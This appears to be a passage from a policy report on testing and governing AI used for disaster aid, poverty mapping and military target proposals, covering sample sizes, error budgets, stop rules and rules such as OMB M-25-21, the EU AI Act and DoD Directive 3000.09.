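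An "independent" local test can mean several things. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House budget office memorandum on AI in federal agencies known as M-25-21, calls for a reviewer inside the agency who had no part in developing the system. That reviewer is better than none but still works for the people who want the system. A national statistics office or a university with no stake in the product is a stronger choice.

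If a supplier refuses to hand over the model, the memorandum tells agencies to query the service and observe its answers, or to give the supplier test data and collect the results. Querying the service is safer. If the supplier must receive the images, the agency should withhold the correct answers and use new images for the next round, because developers can tune a model to a test they have already seen.

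The limit on errors should apply to the group with the worst result. Suppose four-fifths of destroyed houses are in towns, and a damage map finds 90% of those but only 50% of the ones in the countryside. It finds 82% overall, so it would pass if it only had to find 80% of all destroyed houses.

### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases depends on the error rate that the testers expect and how precisely they want to know it:

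cases needed = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the expected error rate, *d* is the margin on either side, and 1.96 is the standard figure for a range that should contain the true rate 95% of the time. For an error rate near 10% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 865 cases. Someone has to establish the truth about every one of them. Halving the margin quadruples the work:

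| Margin around a 10% error rate | Verified cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points either way | 139 |
| 3 points | 385 |
| 2 points | 865 |
| 1 point | 3,458 |

If a system's error rate must not exceed 10%, an official should compare that limit with the top of the plausible range for the true rate, not with the rate measured in a test. If a test of 300 cases finds 24 errors, the measured rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 12%, so the test has not shown that the system meets the limit.

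The formula assumes that cases are independent, but neighbouring houses stand in the same floodwater and appear in the same image, so the software tends to be right or wrong about them together. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*, where *m* is the number of houses visited in each cluster and *c* measures how alike their errors are. With 20 houses per street and a *c* of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and the required sample rises from 865 cases to about 2,500. Visiting fewer houses per street on more streets costs more in travel but requires far fewer houses in total.

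Splitting the result by group also leaves fewer cases for estimating each error rate. If a fifth of the 865 cases come from towns, the urban error rate is based on 173 cases, and its margin of error grows to about 4.5 points. To know the rate to within 2 points in each of four regions, the agency needs about 3,460 cases in total.

An agency can measure how many destroyed buildings a map misses only by checking buildings that were destroyed. In the town where a storm destroyed 500 of 10,000 buildings, inspectors visiting buildings at random would have to see about 2,000 to find 100 destroyed ones. Even then, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The agency can add cases from earlier storms to the test, but those storms may have caused a different kind of damage.

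A system that makes no errors in 300 checks could still have a true error rate near 1%, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of checks. In a campaign of 1,000 strikes, a 1% error rate would mean about ten wrong targets. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 checks without an error, and a single error among them raises the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000. An army that has real images of only 20 enemy launchers can't do enough checks to show this. It may still have good reasons to use the software, but it can't claim that testing has shown such errors to be rare.

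### What visits to flagged buildings leave out

In the town with 500 destroyed buildings, the map flagged 875. If inspectors visit all 875, they remove the 475 false positives and confirm 400 destroyed buildings, but they find none of the 100 that the map missed.

Random visits to 300 of the unflagged buildings would find about three more. That would prove that the map misses houses but give only a rough estimate of how many, since three in 300 is consistent with anything from about 20 to 260 missed buildings in the whole town. The visits also wouldn't help the families in the other 97 missed buildings.

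Open applications find missed families faster than random visits do. Suppose 60 of the 100 missed families apply for help, along with 200 households whose homes are still standing. Inspectors then find a destroyed home in roughly one of every four visits, compared with one in 91 when they choose unflagged buildings at random. The 40 families who don't apply may be in hospital, staying with relatives in another town or without a working phone. Neighbours and local officials can report some of their houses. The random visits should continue, to estimate how many destroyed houses nobody has reported.

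An agency that plans to use a damage map for payments therefore has to budget for three kinds of visit. If it can pay only for visits to the 875 flagged buildings, it should not use the map as a list of who qualifies, even if the map scored well in testing.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Any error rate in such a test looks bad compared with a perfect record, which no agency has. OMB's memorandum requires agencies to compare a high-impact system's expected benefit with their existing processes and to consider the effects of both using and not using AI. The result depends on which alternative the agency compares the system with.

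Supporters of a system tend to compare it with something weak. The weakest comparison is with giving no aid, since even handing out money by lottery would be better than that. This comparison can justify spending the money, but it doesn't show that the system is a good way to spend it. Opponents can make the opposite mistake and compare the system with a household survey that nobody has time to carry out. In Togo, a questionnaire covering every household would have missed fewer poor people than the phone model, but no such data existed in 2020 and people needed money within months.

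A system should be compared with the best other method that the same agency could finish by the same date for the same money. Sometimes that is an old survey, and then the agency has to test the survey too, as the researchers in Nigeria did. The satellite map did better there because the survey had no data for most wards, and a government with a recent census might get the opposite result. The cost of the new system should include everything it needs, such as reviewers and random visits, because the agency could have spent that money on more interviewers.

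Systems that propose strike targets are usually compared with human analysts, who also make mistakes. But comparing only error rates leaves out the effect of speed. If analysts propose 100 targets and 5% are wrong, five strikes hit the wrong place. If software helps the same staff propose 1,000 targets and only 2% are wrong, 20 strikes hit the wrong place, so the more accurate system harms more people. Whether the extra strikes are worth it is a military and moral judgement, and the approving official should see both the error rate and the expected number of wrong strikes before making it. The official should also consider forgoing some of the strikes.

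### The case for use in an emergency

Suppose ten inspectors can each visit 15 houses a day in the storm-hit town. With the map, they can check the 875 flagged buildings in about six days and reach 400 of the 500 destroyed homes. Going street by street without it, they would reach about 44 destroyed homes in the same time and need 67 days to cover all 10,000 buildings. Although more than half of the flags are wrong, using the map gets help to most of the families weeks earlier.

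The map's advantage is smaller in practice, because crews who ask residents where the damage is won't search at random. A fair comparison would use the order in which they would have searched without the map. But the map would have to be very poor to do worse than that, and each wrong flag takes up less than an hour of an inspector's time.

An agency in a hurry can shorten some steps without skipping them. Writing down the purpose, the dates of the images, the names and the stopping rule takes an afternoon. The local test can run while the work goes on, because the first day's visits show whether the map works in this town. If 46 of the first 100 flagged buildings prove to be destroyed, the map is as accurate as it was in earlier tests. If only ten are, there is a problem with the image, the outlines or the model, and the crews should go back to asking residents.

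This kind of approval should be narrow. It should let the map set the order of visits but keep unflagged streets on the list, and it should expire after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it. Without an expiry date, officials may still be using a map approved in a hurry for rescue work to decide repair grants a year later.

### The case for refusal when errors kill

The argument from urgency depends on being able to correct errors later, which is impossible after a strike. As the Barisha case shows, the attacker may take years just to establish whom it hit.

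In the city with 10 command posts among 10,000 buildings, the classifier flagged 8 of the command posts and about 500 other buildings. Suppose reviewers approve all 8 and wrongly approve 8.5% of the others, which is the best result in the face recognition experiment described earlier. They would then approve about 50 targets, of which 42 are wrong. For nine in ten approved targets to be command posts, the reviewers would have to reject 99.8% of the false flags. Professional satellite image analysts should do better than untrained volunteers comparing faces, but nobody has published evidence that they reject false flags at that rate. Without such evidence, or other intelligence that removes most of the false flags first, the right decision is to refuse permission to use the system.

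Commanders can reasonably object that refusing to use a system can also lead to deaths, because a launcher that nobody finds may fire on a city. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows for this kind of risk. It requires senior officials to approve most weapons that choose their own targets, but it exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack and fire only at objects such as incoming missiles. In those cases there are only seconds to act, few civilian objects look like the target, and holding fire puts people in immediate danger. Most of these conditions are absent when software proposes a building in a city as a target.

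Urgency is a stronger reason to use the software against moving launchers than against fixed sites. A commander who relies on it should produce a trial comparing analysts alone with analysts using the software, because a general claim that the war is urgent would justify even a bad system.

A command can also refuse some uses of a classifier and allow others. For example, it can let the classifier take targets off a list before letting it add any. Software that checks approved sites for playgrounds, new walls or hospital markings can raise a false alarm, but that only takes up some of an analyst's time and perhaps delays a strike. Staff may still treat the absence of an alarm as clearance, as some people at Central Command reportedly did with Maven. Testing the software on planted cases would show how many schools it misses, and staff should know that figure.

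### Writing the stopping rule

Software companies often use an "error budget". When a service fails more often than its owners agreed to accept, they stop releasing new versions until they have found and fixed the cause. Hudson describes it in the article that proposes a civilian stop rule for military AI. The practice also suits aid, where the outside inspector's rule for suspending a damage map works the same way.

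A rule that depends on counting mistakes works badly for strikes, because hundreds of people could die before the mistakes reached a number that stood out from chance. Hudson's rule suits strikes better, because one credible report of grave civilian harm is enough to trigger it. The law already requires an attacker to call off an attack once it is clear that the target is not military, but it does not require anyone to examine the other targets from the same list.

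A system may need a new review even if no one has found errors in it. A new version of the model, a different sensor, a new country or a change of season can invalidate the old test results. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of an already approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures change substantially. An aid agency could use much the same list, replacing the enemy's countermeasures with the kind of disaster.

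The person who can order a stop should not have superiors who judge them by speed or the number of cases processed. That person also has to be in the organisation that uses the system. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, orders national security agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This has obvious military reasons, but it also means that a supplier who discovers a serious fault can't switch the system off on its own. Contracts should at least oblige the supplier to report the fault the same day to the person who can order a stop.

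Before restarting a system, staff should know what caused the error and test the repaired system on new cases. Retesting it on the cases it got wrong shows only that those have been fixed.

### Rules that require checks before use

OMB's memorandum is the most detailed of the existing rules. Russell Vought, OMB's director, issued it in April 2025 to replace a Biden administration memorandum. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both versions to the same decade of work by civil society groups, companies and academics, which may explain why the requirement for checks survived a change of government. The requirement applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. AI used in emergency services, decisions on federal benefits or attacks that could seriously injure people is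 presumed to be high-impact.

For those uses, agencies have to test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, train the operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. The official who accepts the risk has to sign the assessment. Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this, and have to stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. These duties nearly match the gates above, but the memorandum sets no maximum error rate or minimum test size.

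The memorandum leaves four large gaps. First, an agency can decide that images are only one input among several, and therefore not a principal basis for the decision. FEMA could make that argument for many of its payments, because it weighs images together with flood data and inspections. The official who makes such a finding has to put it in writing, and the agency has to publish a summary. Second, small, short pilots are exempt. People can opt out of them "when possible", but that is hard to arrange for a satellite photograph of a street. Third, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and a manager in a disaster is likely to describe a slow test that way. Fourth, the memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights.

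The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and suppliers struggled to work out at which stage of a purchase the risk assessments should happen. Refusing a system is most expensive after the contract is signed, so the local test should come before then.

The European Union's AI Act has wider reach but isn't yet in full effect. Its high-risk uses include software that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, and software that sets the priority of emergency call-outs. Developers of such systems will have to test their accuracy, keep records and design them for human oversight, and public bodies will have to assess the effect on people's rights before first using them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into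 force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

Even then, the Act's rule on benefits might not cover a poverty map. The rule refers to the eligibility of people, and a ministry could argue that a map ranking districts assesses places instead. A charity spending its own money is not a public authority, so the rule would not apply to it. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a relief agency and an army use the same product, the Act covers its use for relief but not for targeting.

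Most countries have a legal duty to review weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Such a review determines whether a weapon could be used lawfully, but a missile that passes can still hit a school because of a bad database entry. It is also unclear whether software that only suggests targets is a means of warfare.

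Directive 3000.09 has the same weakness. It requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and for most autonomous weapons it requires three senior officials to approve the system before development and again before it enters service. But it does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", and weapons that fire only at targets a person has selected don't need the senior approval. OMB's memorandum excludes national security systems and refers their users to other policies, including this directive. Neither policy covers Maven, which proposes targets but does not fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would need a new definition.

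Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but enter service as semi-autonomous because doctrine and policy restrict them. Outsiders can't check how the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the accountability problems that autonomous weapons raise.

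These rules are changing. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, but no new text was publicly known by early December. The memorandum also cancelled the Biden administration's guidance on AI in national security and ordered a replacement by the same deadline. The replacement should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate", so it may or may not close the gap that Maven falls into.

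Congress may act as well. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the directive's review process into law, require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and set up a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's independent test office would have to confirm that the systems work in realistic conditions, though the proposed Pentagon budget would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Hudson reports that the House committee's version would extend the Pentagon's policy to software that materially influences target development, including Maven, but contains no automatic stop after civilian deaths. In late October, the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was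 still urging legislators to include such limits in the final bill.

Humanitarian guidance is voluntary, so it cannot force anyone to stop using a system. The Core Humanitarian Standard, which many relief organisations have adopted, commits them to giving people a safe way to complain, but it sets no accuracy test for software used to choose whom to help. In advice on military AI that Hudson cites, the Red Cross recommends holding reviews after attacks and re-testing or suspending systems whose reliability or legality is in doubt.

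| Use | Rule that clearly requires a check before use | Why the check may not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Togo's government ranks cantons by satellite | None of these | US and EU rules don't bind it |
| A US charity picks hurricane areas from a damage map | None of these | It is not a federal agency |
| FEMA refuses a household mainly because of an image | M-25-21 | A pilot exemption or a waiver |
| FEMA uses a map as one input among several | Possibly none | The map may not be a "principal basis" |
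| A European ministry uses software to decide who gets benefits | EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Software that ranks only districts may fall outside it |
| Maven proposes a building to a US analyst | None of these clearly | It is a national security system but arguably not a weapon |
| A US weapon selects and attacks its own targets | Directive 3000.09 | Exemptions for some defensive systems, and reviews that outsiders can't see |
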